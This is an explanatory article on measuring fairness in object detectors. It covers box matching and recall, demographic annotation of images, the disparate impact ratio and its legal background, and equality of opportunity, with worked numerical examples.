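# Disparate impact and equality of opportunity as fairness measures for object detectors, and why they can disagree

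## How object detectors are scored, and how people are sorted into groups

An object detector is a program that draws a rectangle around each thing it recognises in an image and labels it, for example as "person", "car" or "dog". Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, and cameras use them to find faces. Every detector misses some people, and it may miss some groups more often than others, such as dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, or children more often than adults. Researchers often describe such an imbalance with one of two measures. The disparate impact ratio comes from American employment law, and equality of opportunity comes from research on classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. The two measures can disagree about which of two detectors treats people more evenly, or about whether a change to a detector has reduced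 the imbalance. To see why, one needs to know what the measures are calculated from, including how researchers decide that a detector has "found" a person.

### From image to matched boxes

An object detector produces a large set of candidate boxes for each image. Each candidate consists of the coordinates of a box, an object class and a confidence score, which expresses how probable it is that the box holds an object of that class (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*). *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new member of the widely used YOLO family of fast detectors that has two output branches, one of which produces 8,400 candidates per image.

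Most candidate boxes are useless, so the operator sets a confidence threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards every box that scores below it. The operator can change the threshold after training, so the same network can give quite different sets of boxes for the same photograph.

Several of the surviving boxes will usually surround the same person, and the traditional way to remove the duplicates is non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the most confident box, deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next most confident box that remains. Most detectors built on convolutional networks (long the standard models for image recognition) still do this, according to Jocher and colleagues. In crowds, the software may delete a correct box as a duplicate, because people standing close together produce heavily overlapping boxes. Some newer designs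 skip the step. The default branch of YOLO26 learns during training to give one box per object, and it outputs at most 300 boxes per image. The other branch still needs suppression, which takes extra time, but it is usually slightly more accurate.

Evaluators then compare the predicted boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators, which stand in for the truth. A predicted box will almost never match an annotator's box to the pixel, so evaluators need a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. IoU drops quickly as boxes move out of alignment. Sliding a box sideways by a third of its width lowers its IoU with its original position to 0.5. Evaluators typically accept a match at an IoU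 of 0.5 or higher, or 0.75 or higher if they care about tight boxes.

Asad, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe the matching procedure in *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*, and it works the same way for people as for apples. The evaluator takes the predicted boxes in descending order of confidence and compares each one with the annotated box it overlaps most, among those not yet matched. If the IoU is at least 0.5, the two are matched and the prediction is a true positive; otherwise it is a false positive. Any annotated box left unmatched at the end is a false negative, here a person the detector missed. Ordinary detection has no true negatives, unlike classification, because nobody can count the places where a detector correctly drew no box.

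When a detector handles many kinds of object, a box must also have the right class to count as a match, as in the rules in *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020). A well-placed box labelled "bicycle" does not count as finding the cyclist. Matching is one-to-one, so an extra box on a person who already has a matched box is a false positive.

*Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which chooses all the pairings at once, instead of working down the sorted list. The choice can change the result in a crowd, though not for a lone pedestrian. Suppose a man stands partly in front of a woman. The more confident of two predicted boxes has an IoU of 0.60 with the woman and 0.55 with the man, while the less confident box has 0.55 with the woman and only 0.09 with the man. An evaluator working down the sorted list gives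 the confident box to the woman. The remaining box overlaps the man too little to count, so the evaluator reports one person found out of two. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes total overlap, so it pairs the confident box with the man and the other with the woman, and both people count as found.

### Recall, precision and their averages

In a made-up example, a photograph contains four people, Ann, Ben, Carla and David, and the detector returns five boxes labeled "person". The evaluator sorts the boxes by confidence and requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match.

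| Box | Confidence | Overlaps most with | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Ann | 0.88 | true positive |
| 2 | 0.90 | Ben | 0.72 | true positive |
| 3 | 0.75 | Ben | 0.64 | false positive (Ben already has a box) |
| 4 | 0.60 | Carla | 0.57 | true positive |
| 5 | 0.40 | nobody (a coat stand) | 0 | false positive |

David has no box at all, so David is the one false negative.

Recall is the share of the people present whom the detector finds, or true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives. Here it is 3/4, or 0.75, and the coat stand doesn't affect it. The fairness literature often calls recall the true-positive rate (TPR). The miss rate is one minus recall, here 0.25. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, or true positives divided by true positives plus false positives. Here it is 3/5, or 0.60, and David doesn't affect it.

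Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, boxes 4 and 5 disappear, recall falls to 0.50 and precision rises to 0.67. A lower threshold typically raises recall and lowers precision, sometimes by a lot. Asad and colleagues ran six detectors at a threshold of 0.05, and one of them, RT-DETR-L, found 97% of the 1,511 apples in their validation images with a precision of 22%. Those figures imply roughly 6,500 predicted boxes, of which about 5,000 matched no apple, and recall doesn't count those errors.

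Average precision (AP) is the usual way to avoid choosing a single, arbitrary confidence threshold. The evaluator pools the predicted boxes from all images, sorts them by confidence, recalculates precision and recall after each box, and takes the area under the resulting curve. By convention, the precision at each level of recall is the highest the detector achieves at that level or any higher one. In the invented photograph, boxes 1 and 2 take recall to 0.50 with perfect precision, box 4 takes it to 0.75 with a precision of 0.75, and recall goes no higher. The area is 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP), the main score in most detector papers, averages AP over all object classes. Since the release of COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, it has been standard to average over ten IoU thresholds too, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps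 of 0.05.

Scores drop sharply at the stricter thresholds. YOLO11n, the best of the apple detectors by this standard, had a mean average precision of 0.96 at an IoU of 0.5 but 0.61 across the ten levels. It found the apples well but was much less good at drawing tight boxes around them.

Recall can be averaged over IoU levels in the same way, and the resulting average recall matters more for fairness work. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (2015) introduced it, averaging over IoU from 0.5 to 1, to judge methods that suggest which regions of an image to examine more closely. Later evaluations mostly use the same ten levels as for precision. In the photograph, the detector finds three of the four people at IoU thresholds of 0.50 and 0.55, two at 0.60 to 0.70, one at 0.75 to 0.85 and nobody at 0.90 or 0.95. The average is 0.375, half the recall that the same five boxes get at the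 loosest threshold. The names are easy to confuse, because Pathiraja and colleagues, like many others, write AR@0.5 or AR@0.75 for recall at a single IoU level and mAR for the mean over all ten.

All of these scores depend on the annotated boxes, which can be incomplete. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) notes that COCO's validation set of 5,000 images has about 37,000 annotated objects, while two later re-annotations of it have 41,000 and 47,000. Recall is therefore only the share of annotated people that the detector finds. If the annotators overlooked somebody, failing to detect that person doesn't lower recall, and a correct box around them counts as a false positive.

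### Where the group labels come from

Computing recall for a group requires knowing which of the annotated people belong to it, and photographs seldom come with that information. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares 27 image collections that researchers have used in fairness evaluations. Most were scraped from the internet or taken from other scraped collections, and densely annotated ones such as COCO contain only limited demographic information, none of it from the people in the pictures. In practice, then, an annotator looks at the person in each box and records which group they appear to belong to.

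The most thorough published example is FACET (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta, 2023), a test set of 32,000 images and 50,000 people. The team trained annotators in six countries, including Kenya and Taiwan, and let them draw boxes for the test set only if their practice boxes reached an IoU of at least 0.85 with reference boxes. The annotators drew a box around each person who fitted one of 52 descriptions, such as nurse, guitarist or skateboarder. For each box they then recorded the person's perceived gender presentation (more stereotypically male, more stereotypically female, or outside the binary), perceived age group (under 25, 25 to 65, over 65) and perceived skin tone, or that they could not tell. The gender groups were very unequal, with about 33,000 people labelled as more stereotypically male, 10,000 as more stereotypically female and 95 as outside the binary.

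Annotators commonly use one of two scales to label skin tone. The dermatologist Thomas B. Fitzpatrick devised the older one to classify skin colour and the skin's response to ultraviolet light. It has six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and *HyperVein*, a paper on imaging the veins of the hand, lists among its uses assessing skin-cancer risk and choosing laser settings for hair removal. Gustafson and colleagues decided against it because it mainly indicates who will burn in the sun, offers little variety at the dark end, and had been found unreliable for labelling images in earlier work. They chose the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale, named after the sociologist Ellis Monk, which has ten steps from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), describes how skin looks, and was made with computer vision in mind.

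Three annotators rated each person in FACET, and each had to select at least two neighbouring skin tones, on the view that skin tone in a photograph is a range rather than a point. FACET's published counts add up to about 134,000 tone labels for 50,000 people, even though some 18,000 of those people also have the label "unknown". Many people therefore belong to several tone groups, so a table of FACET results does not compare ten separate populations. For example, the recall for tone 5 and the recall for tone 6 are calculated partly from the same people.

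All of these labels are judgements about appearance. Gustafson and colleagues warn that perceived skin tone is no proxy for race or ethnicity, and that nobody can determine a person's gender from an image. Annotators also disagree about appearance itself. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three annotators place the same 1,000 people on the Monk scale. The annotators agreed exactly 38.8% of the time on average, and to within one step 88% of the time. The alternative is to ask people to describe themselves. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes a collection of photographs for fairness testing whose participants reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age group. But the ancestry a person reports is different from how they look, which is what a camera responds to.

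Once people are labeled by group, the evaluator matches boxes over the whole image as before. It then calculates each group's recall by dividing the number of matched people in the group by the number of annotated people in it. If the annotators had put Ann and Ben in a lighter-skinned group and Carla and David in a darker-skinned one, recall would be 2/2 for the lighter-skinned group and 1/2 for the darker-skinned group, with miss rates of 0 and 0.5.

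False positives can't be divided by group in this way. The coat stand has no skin tone, so assigning the mistake to either group would be arbitrary. Gustafson and colleagues give this as their reason for basing FACET's evaluation on recall. Their annotation rule is another reason to use recall, though they do not stress it. A bystander who fits none of the 52 descriptions gets no box, so correctly detecting that person would lower the detector's precision.

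Overall recall, the figure a developer is most likely to quote, is an average of the group recalls weighted by the number of people in each group. When one group is small, the average can be high even if the detector misses many people in that group. For example, if recall is 0.95 for 900 lighter-skinned people and 0.75 for 100 darker-skinned people, overall recall is 0.93, although the detector misses one in four of the darker-skinned people and one in twenty of the others.

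## The disparate impact ratio and its deviation from the ideal value of 1

Many researchers compare recall between groups with a single number, the disparate impact ratio (DI). It is the rate at which a worse-off group gets a favourable outcome divided by the rate for a better-off group. A value of 1 means that the two rates are equal, and 0.5 means that the worse-off group gets the outcome half as often as the better-off group. American regulators devised the ratio for hiring, and computer scientists later adopted it along with a cut-off of 0.8.

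### From a court ruling to a ratio

The doctrine of disparate impact goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the work, and both disproportionately kept out Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The justices ruled against the company anyway, because they read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination, as also forbidding practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". But an employer could keep a test that shut out Black applicants if the test had a real connection to job performance, since Congress had not meant to "guarantee a job to every person regardless of qualifications".

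The justices did not set how large an imbalance had to be before it counted. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, supplied a figure in 1978 when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets the positive decision. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of an employer who selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.74, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

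That ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law. Disparate-impact claims follow a three-step procedure that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

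Suppose a delivery company rejects anyone who cannot lift 40 kg, and women pass at half the rate of men. The ratio is 0.5, far below four-fifths. The company says its drivers lift heavy parcels all day. A rejected applicant says no parcel weighs more than 25 kg, so a 25 kg test would find equally capable drivers and exclude fewer women. A court has to settle this dispute with evidence about the parcels, because the ratio doesn't show how much drivers need to lift.

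A low ratio does not entitle an employer to throw out a test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

### What is left of the doctrine in 2026

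Federal agencies have largely stopped using disparate impact, though it remains in the statute. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects the doctrine because, in a passage the Justice Department quotes, "it creates a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination where outcomes differ. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the doctrine. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the Education Department had done the same for schools. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal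 Trade Commission gave up such cases soon afterwards.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. Its lawyers argue that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will start to hire by race, and that the Constitution forbids the government to encourage this. They see disparate impact only as a means of exposing practices that probably hide intentional discrimination. They presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and they would let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it reasonably serves a valid business purpose.

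The EEOC has also moved to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the agency noted that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

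None of this changes Title VII. The opinion is neither a court judgment nor legislation, and it binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still sue under the federal statute and state laws. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the statute still protects applicants whom AI tools screen. New York City requires automated hiring tools to undergo a yearly independent audit that reports selection rates and impact ratios, according to Barach (2026) in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*.

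Former EEOC leaders also dispute the constitutional argument. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they reply that the Supreme Court has enforced both halves of Title VII for years without finding a conflict with equal protection. They also object that the Justice Department relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*. The Court has never settled the matter, and the *Ricci* majority expressly declined to decide whether a fear of disparate-impact liability could justify discriminatory treatment under the Constitution.

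### The formula

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the four-fifths rule into a definition that computer scientists could apply to any set of yes-or-no decisions:

DI = P(positive decision | disadvantaged group) ÷ P(positive decision | reference group)

The vertical bar means "among", so the numerator is the disadvantaged group's selection rate. Under their definition, a data set has disparate impact if the ratio is 0.8 or lower. The regulation's threshold is "less than" four-fifths, so a ratio of exactly 0.8 counts as disparate impact only under their definition. They add that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, that the Supreme Court has resisted any "rigid mathematical formula" for it, and that their definition does not account for statistical significance.

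An online textbook chapter, *Group Fairness Metrics*, has a convenient example. It uses invented hiring records to train a simple model that predicts whom an employer will hire, and then applies the model to 1,200 other applicants. Taking men as the reference group gives these results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | DI | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 654 | 148 | 22.6% | 1 | 0 |
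| Women | 444 | 66 | 14.9% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Non-binary | 102 | 11 | 10.8% | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Four-fifths of the men's rate is 18.1%, and the rates for both other groups are below that. The model would have had to select 81 women instead of 66 to meet this threshold for women.

The ratio doesn't depend on whether the selected people could do the job. The program that produced these figures receives the true labels (the record of who was actually hired) but ignores them, according to a comment in its code. The ratio would still be 0.66 if the model had chosen the 66 least qualified women, and it would be close to the ideal value of 1 if the model had chosen 100 women at random.

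The corresponding ideal is demographic parity, which requires every group to have the same selection rate. A classifier satisfies it exactly when the ratio is 1.

Feldman and colleagues also showed that when selection rates are unequal, a person's group can be predicted from the decisions with better accuracy than chance. If the employer selects 67% of Black and 90% of white applicants, someone who sees only the decisions can guess that everyone selected is white and everyone rejected is Black. That guess is wrong for 67% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white ones, an average error of 38.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They proved that a data set allows a decision rule with a ratio of 0.8 or lower exactly when the group can be predicted with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the disadvantaged group's selection rate. In the example this limit is 41.6%, which is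 above the 38.5% error of the simple guess.

An auditor can use this to check the data before anyone builds the hiring software. If even the best predictor cannot infer an applicant's group from the other information in the file, no software that uses only that information can violate the rule. But the check is weak when selection is rare. For an employer who selects 2% of the disadvantaged group, the limit is 49.75%, and hardly any real predictor is reliable enough to distinguish that from random guessing.

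### Which group goes underneath, and how far is far

The formula needs a reference group, and there is more than one way to choose it. Feldman and colleagues always use the majority group, while the regulation uses the group with the highest selection rate. The two choices agree when the majority has the highest rate, as in the table, but can otherwise give different results. Suppose an employer selects 20% of the majority, 30% of one minority and 17% of another. With the majority as the reference, the lowest ratio is 17/20, or 0.85, and the employer passes. With the highest-rate group as the reference, the second minority's ratio is 0.57 and the majority's is 0.67, so the employer fails for both groups.

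With a fixed reference group, the ratio can exceed 1. In the table, using women as the reference would give men a ratio of 1.52. Many programmers avoid this by dividing the lowest rate by the highest. The software library Fairlearn, whose documentation includes *Common fairness metrics*, does so in its function for the demographic parity ratio, which gives 0.48 for the hiring data. In *Towards Fair Face Verification*, Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023) get the same effect for two groups by calculating the ratio both ways round and keeping the smaller result. The value always lies between 0 and 1, but it no longer shows which group did worse. For that reason, *Group Fairness Metrics* recommends looking at every group's rate when exploring results by hand.

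The choice matters more once researchers turn the ratio into a distance from 1. The deviation from ideal disparate impact is |1 − DI|, where 0 means parity. When the lowest rate is the numerator, the deviation is the fraction by which the worst-off group's rate falls below the best-off group's. In the table, the deviation of 0.34 for women means that their selection rate is 34% lower than the men's.

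With a fixed reference group, the deviation depends on which group is favored as well as on the size of the imbalance. Suppose a company selects 40% of women and 50% of men. With men as the reference, DI is 0.8 and the deviation is 0.20. If the company swaps the rates, DI becomes 1.25 and the deviation 0.25, although the imbalance is the same size. This difference grows with the imbalance. If one group has half the other's rate, the deviation is 0.5 when the reference group has the higher rate and 1 when it has the lower rate. The deviation can't exceed 1 when DI is below 1, but it has no upper limit when DI is above 1.

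The choice of which rate goes in the numerator of the disparate impact (DI) ratio can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A has a ratio of 0.82 and system B has a ratio of 1.20, both against the same reference group. By |1 − DI|, A is closer to parity, with a deviation of 0.18 against B's 0.20. If the lower rate always goes in the numerator, B's ratio becomes 0.83 and its deviation falls to 0.17, while A's stays at 0.18, so B is closer. Anyone who compares deviations across studies therefore has to check how each study built its ratio.

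Taking the logarithm of the ratio puts equal imbalances in opposite directions at equal distances from the ideal, which becomes 0. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223 and that of 1.25 is +0.223. The sign also shows which group has the higher selection rate. However, the logarithm is undefined when a group's selection rate is zero, and few readers know intuitively what 0.223 means.

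Subtracting the rates instead of dividing them avoids both problems. In the hiring data, the largest difference is 11.8 percentage points, between men and non-binary applicants, and parity again means 0. However, a difference and a ratio measure different things and can behave quite differently on the same data. *Group Fairness Metrics* splits its applicants by their score on a job-related test. The model selected 5.1% of women and 8.8% of men with the lowest score, and 34.6% of women and 56.1% of men with the highest. The difference between women and men grows from 3.6 points to 21.5, while the ratio changes only from 0.59 to 0.62.

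The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. For the employer who selects 67% of Black and 90% of white applicants, the ratio of selection rates is 0.74, which sounds like a moderate shortfall, but the ratio of rejection rates, 33% to 10%, is 3.3. The difference is 23 percentage points either way.

Software documentation can be confusing about the ideal value. Fairlearn gives 1 as the value at parity for its ratio and 0 for its difference. IBM's *Disparate impact evaluation metric* also describes a ratio, but lists 0 as the best possible score and the point at which both groups have equal odds. In IBM's example, a credit model makes a favourable prediction for 80% of unprivileged applicants and 100% of privileged ones, which gives a disparate impact of 80%. By that arithmetic, equal rates give 1, and tuning a model towards 0 would mean denying favourable predictions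 to everyone in the unprivileged group. An ideal of 0 would suit the deviation |1 − DI| or the difference, but not the ratio.

### Why 0.8 has no authority over a pedestrian detector

Researchers have used the 0.8 threshold outside hiring. Sarridis and colleagues studied software that judges whether two photographs show the same face. They cite the 80% threshold used by American employment regulators as an example for their own ratio, but note that the threshold may vary.

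Four US agencies wrote the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8 for the ratio, to settle how employers may use "tests and other selection procedures", according to their statement of purpose in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). A car's camera that detects pedestrians is not an employer's selection procedure. Fairlearn's developers write that the rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law. They describe its use elsewhere as a portability trap, the mistake of taking a tool made for one social setting into another where its assumptions may fail. They also warn that passing the test may give developers a false sense of legal safety, since an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still face legal trouble.

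In law, a ratio below 0.8 usually starts an inquiry, in which the employer can defend the practice. A research paper that declares a model "fair" at 0.81 treats this threshold as a final judgment. The threshold is also unrelated to the harm at stake. If the ratio compares the share of pedestrians found in each group, a detector that finds 90% of one group and 73% of another passes at 0.81, although it misses 10% of the first group and 27% of the second. A researcher can still adopt 0.8 as a convention, but has to justify it on safety grounds rather than legal ones.

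### The objection that parity ignores qualification

Even in hiring, the ratio's usual setting, critics of demographic parity object that equal selection rates are the wrong target if the groups differ in the share of their applicants who are qualified. *Group Fairness Metrics* notes that even a model that makes no mistakes will then miss parity. An employer can also reach parity in a way that harms the group it is supposed to help. Fairlearn's developers quote an example from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The ratio is 1, but the carelessly chosen employees are more likely to do badly, and their poor record then counts against their group.

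The usual reply is that nobody observes qualification directly, and that the recorded decisions and outcomes may reflect discrimination. Barach tests a hiring audit on Adult, a set of American census records that fairness researchers often use, and treats an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome. In these records, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earn that much. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would therefore have a disparate impact ratio of 0.36, and whether that is acceptable depends on why the women earned less. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Griggs* when it ruled that employers may not keep neutral tests that "freeze" the effects of earlier discrimination. Feldman and colleagues argue that lower accuracy may be the desired result in machine learning if the model owed its accuracy to past discrimination.

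This reply gives a good reason to distrust the labels, but it does not show that selection rates would be equal if the labels were accurate. Fairlearn's developers argue that parity is a sensible target if either the data misrepresent the world or the data are accurate but the world they describe is unjust. They write that the measure may not be meaningful if neither is true.

Some researchers compare only people who are alike in some respect that justifies different treatment, an approach called conditional demographic parity. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted men at a higher rate overall, but women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Of 85 departments, four showed bias against women and six showed bias against men. The approach works only if the characteristic held constant is not itself a source of unfairness.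 If the justices in *Griggs* had compared only workers with the same schooling, the figures would not have shown the effect of the diploma requirement, which the workers were challenging.

Possible bias in the true labels gives researchers who audit object detectors much less reason to set those labels aside than it gives employers. In hiring, the label records a judgement about whether somebody deserved a job, and a prejudiced manager may have made it. Whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb is much closer to plain fact, even though annotators do overlook people and may overlook some groups more than others.

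## Equality of opportunity and the gap in true-positive rates

Where the true labels deserve trust, a fairness measure can make use of them. Instead of comparing how often each group gets the positive decision, an auditor can look only at the people who ought to get it and compare how often they do. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned this idea into a criterion for classifiers:

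P(positive decision | truly positive, group A) = P(positive decision | truly positive, group B)

Equality of opportunity requires every group to have the same true-positive rate (TPR), which for a detector is its recall. For a lender, this means that among people who would repay a loan, the same share of each group gets one. A model that makes no mistakes always satisfies the criterion, even if the groups repay at different rates.

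*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) defines the gap in equality of opportunity between two groups as one group's TPR minus the other's, so 0 means parity and the sign shows which group has the higher TPR. A 10-point gap in TPR is also a 10-point gap in miss rate.

Hardt and colleagues also defined a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires equal false-positive rates (FPRs) as well. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, give a loan example with an orange group and a blue group:

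| | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 20 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 28 | 8 |
| Would default | 20 | 20 |
| Would default, but the model approves | 8 | 4 |
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| FPR | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The model fails both criteria. It would satisfy equality of opportunity if it approved 14 of the 20 blue repayers. Equalized odds would also require it to approve 8 of the 20 blue defaulters.

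### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues meet their criteria by choosing a cut-off for each group on the model's existing scores, so the model does not need retraining.

The method is easiest to follow on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR (vertical axis) against the FPR (horizontal axis). Each possible threshold gives one point, from the strictest at the bottom left, which rejects everybody, to the loosest at the top right, which accepts everybody. Each group has its own curve, and the curve is lower for a group whose outcomes the score predicts poorly.

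Equality of opportunity requires points at the same height, meaning the same TPR for every group. A horizontal line at a TPR of 0.8, for example, crosses each group's curve at the threshold that group needs. The decision-maker can then choose the TPR with the lowest total cost. In an example from *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), a threshold of 60% gives the advantaged group a TPR of about 63%. The disadvantaged group has a higher TPR at that threshold, so it needs a stricter threshold of about 70% to match.

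Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point on the graph. Fixed thresholds can achieve this only where the curves meet, and in that example they never do. Hardt and colleagues' solution is to randomise, which equality of opportunity doesn't require. A group gets two thresholds, and the software accepts everybody above the upper one, rejects everybody below the lower one and flips a weighted coin for those in between. This can move a group to a point below its own curve but never above it, so the best-predicted group ends up with decisions as poor as those for the worst-predicted. Similar people can also get different decisions by chance, which Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, see as conflicting with the principle of treating similar individuals similarly. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) calls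 randomising an existing classifier's predictions "intuitively disturbing".

### The credit-score case study

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups. They counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their imaginary lender loses about 4.6 times as much by lending to a defaulter as by refusing someone who would have paid. They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

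| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equality of opportunity removed it by definition, and cost less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

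The percentages do not predict a real lender's losses. At the usual cut-off score of 620, 18% of people default on some account, but the risk on any one new loan is only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the broader definition of default because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

They also argue that the lender should bear the cost of poor prediction. A lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn which members of a small group would repay, so it turns good borrowers away. Equality of opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of good borrowers in each group and absorb the losses from the extra defaults, which gives it a reason to predict better.

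### A benefit and a trustworthy label

Equality of opportunity makes sense only if the positive decision benefits the person who receives it, though the label itself can be bad news. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* applies the criterion to a calculator that estimates whether a child has a urinary tract infection. A high-risk result helps a sick child because it leads to diagnosis and treatment, so sick children of every race should have the same chance of getting that result.

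Garg and colleagues mention a case where this fails: predicting whether a parolee will reoffend. If a board detains everyone it expects to reoffend, equal TPRs mean that it detains the same share of each group's actual reoffenders. The parolees it detains wrongly have the strongest complaint, but they do not enter the calculation. To include them, the board would have to treat not reoffending as the positive label and compare the share of non-reoffenders in each group who go free.

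The other assumption is that the label is correct. Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased, and when it may be, *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* advises against criteria that compare error rates. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests overstates how often Black people reoffend. A common response is to predict a label less affected by this distortion, such as arrests for violent crime.

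Annotation errors can distort the measured gap in true-positive rates. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups cross a street at dusk, and a detector finds 88 from one group and 70 from the other. The annotators overlook 20 people in the second group, all of whom the detector also missed. That group's recorded true-positive rate is 70/80, or 0.875, so the measured gap is half a percentage point instead of 18 points. An auditor can reduce this risk by having several people annotate each image, or by checking the boxes against another sensor.

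Labels also cost money, and they are rarely available once a system is in use. Without true labels, equality of opportunity often cannot be calculated (Mougan Navarro, 2025, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*). For example, a company can count how many people its car detected yesterday, but not how many it passed without detecting.

### One number for several groups

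With more than two groups, researchers usually report the highest recall minus the lowest, which equals the largest difference in recall between any two groups. The result can change if an auditor compares each group only with a fixed reference, such as the largest group.

Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, instead use the standard deviation of recall across groups, as several earlier studies of face detection did. It measures how far the recalls typically lie from their average. The following table applies all of these summaries to two invented detectors, with group 2 as the largest group:

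| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Highest minus lowest | Worst gap from group 2 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.045 |
| Detector B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

For detector A, the average recall is 0.86, and the groups' recalls differ from it by 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. The average of the squared differences is 0.002, and its square root is 0.045. The summaries for this one detector range from 0.045 to 0.12. Detector B is more even when measured by highest minus lowest recall, but detector A is more even by the other two summaries.

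The standard deviation is at most half the gap between the highest and lowest rates, so a "disparity" of 0.05 is much worse if it is a standard deviation than if it is that gap. The standard deviation also shrinks when an auditor adds groups near the average. With four more groups at 0.86, detector A's standard deviation would fall to 0.032, although group 4 would be no better off. The gap is easier to interpret, but it ignores every group between the highest and lowest.

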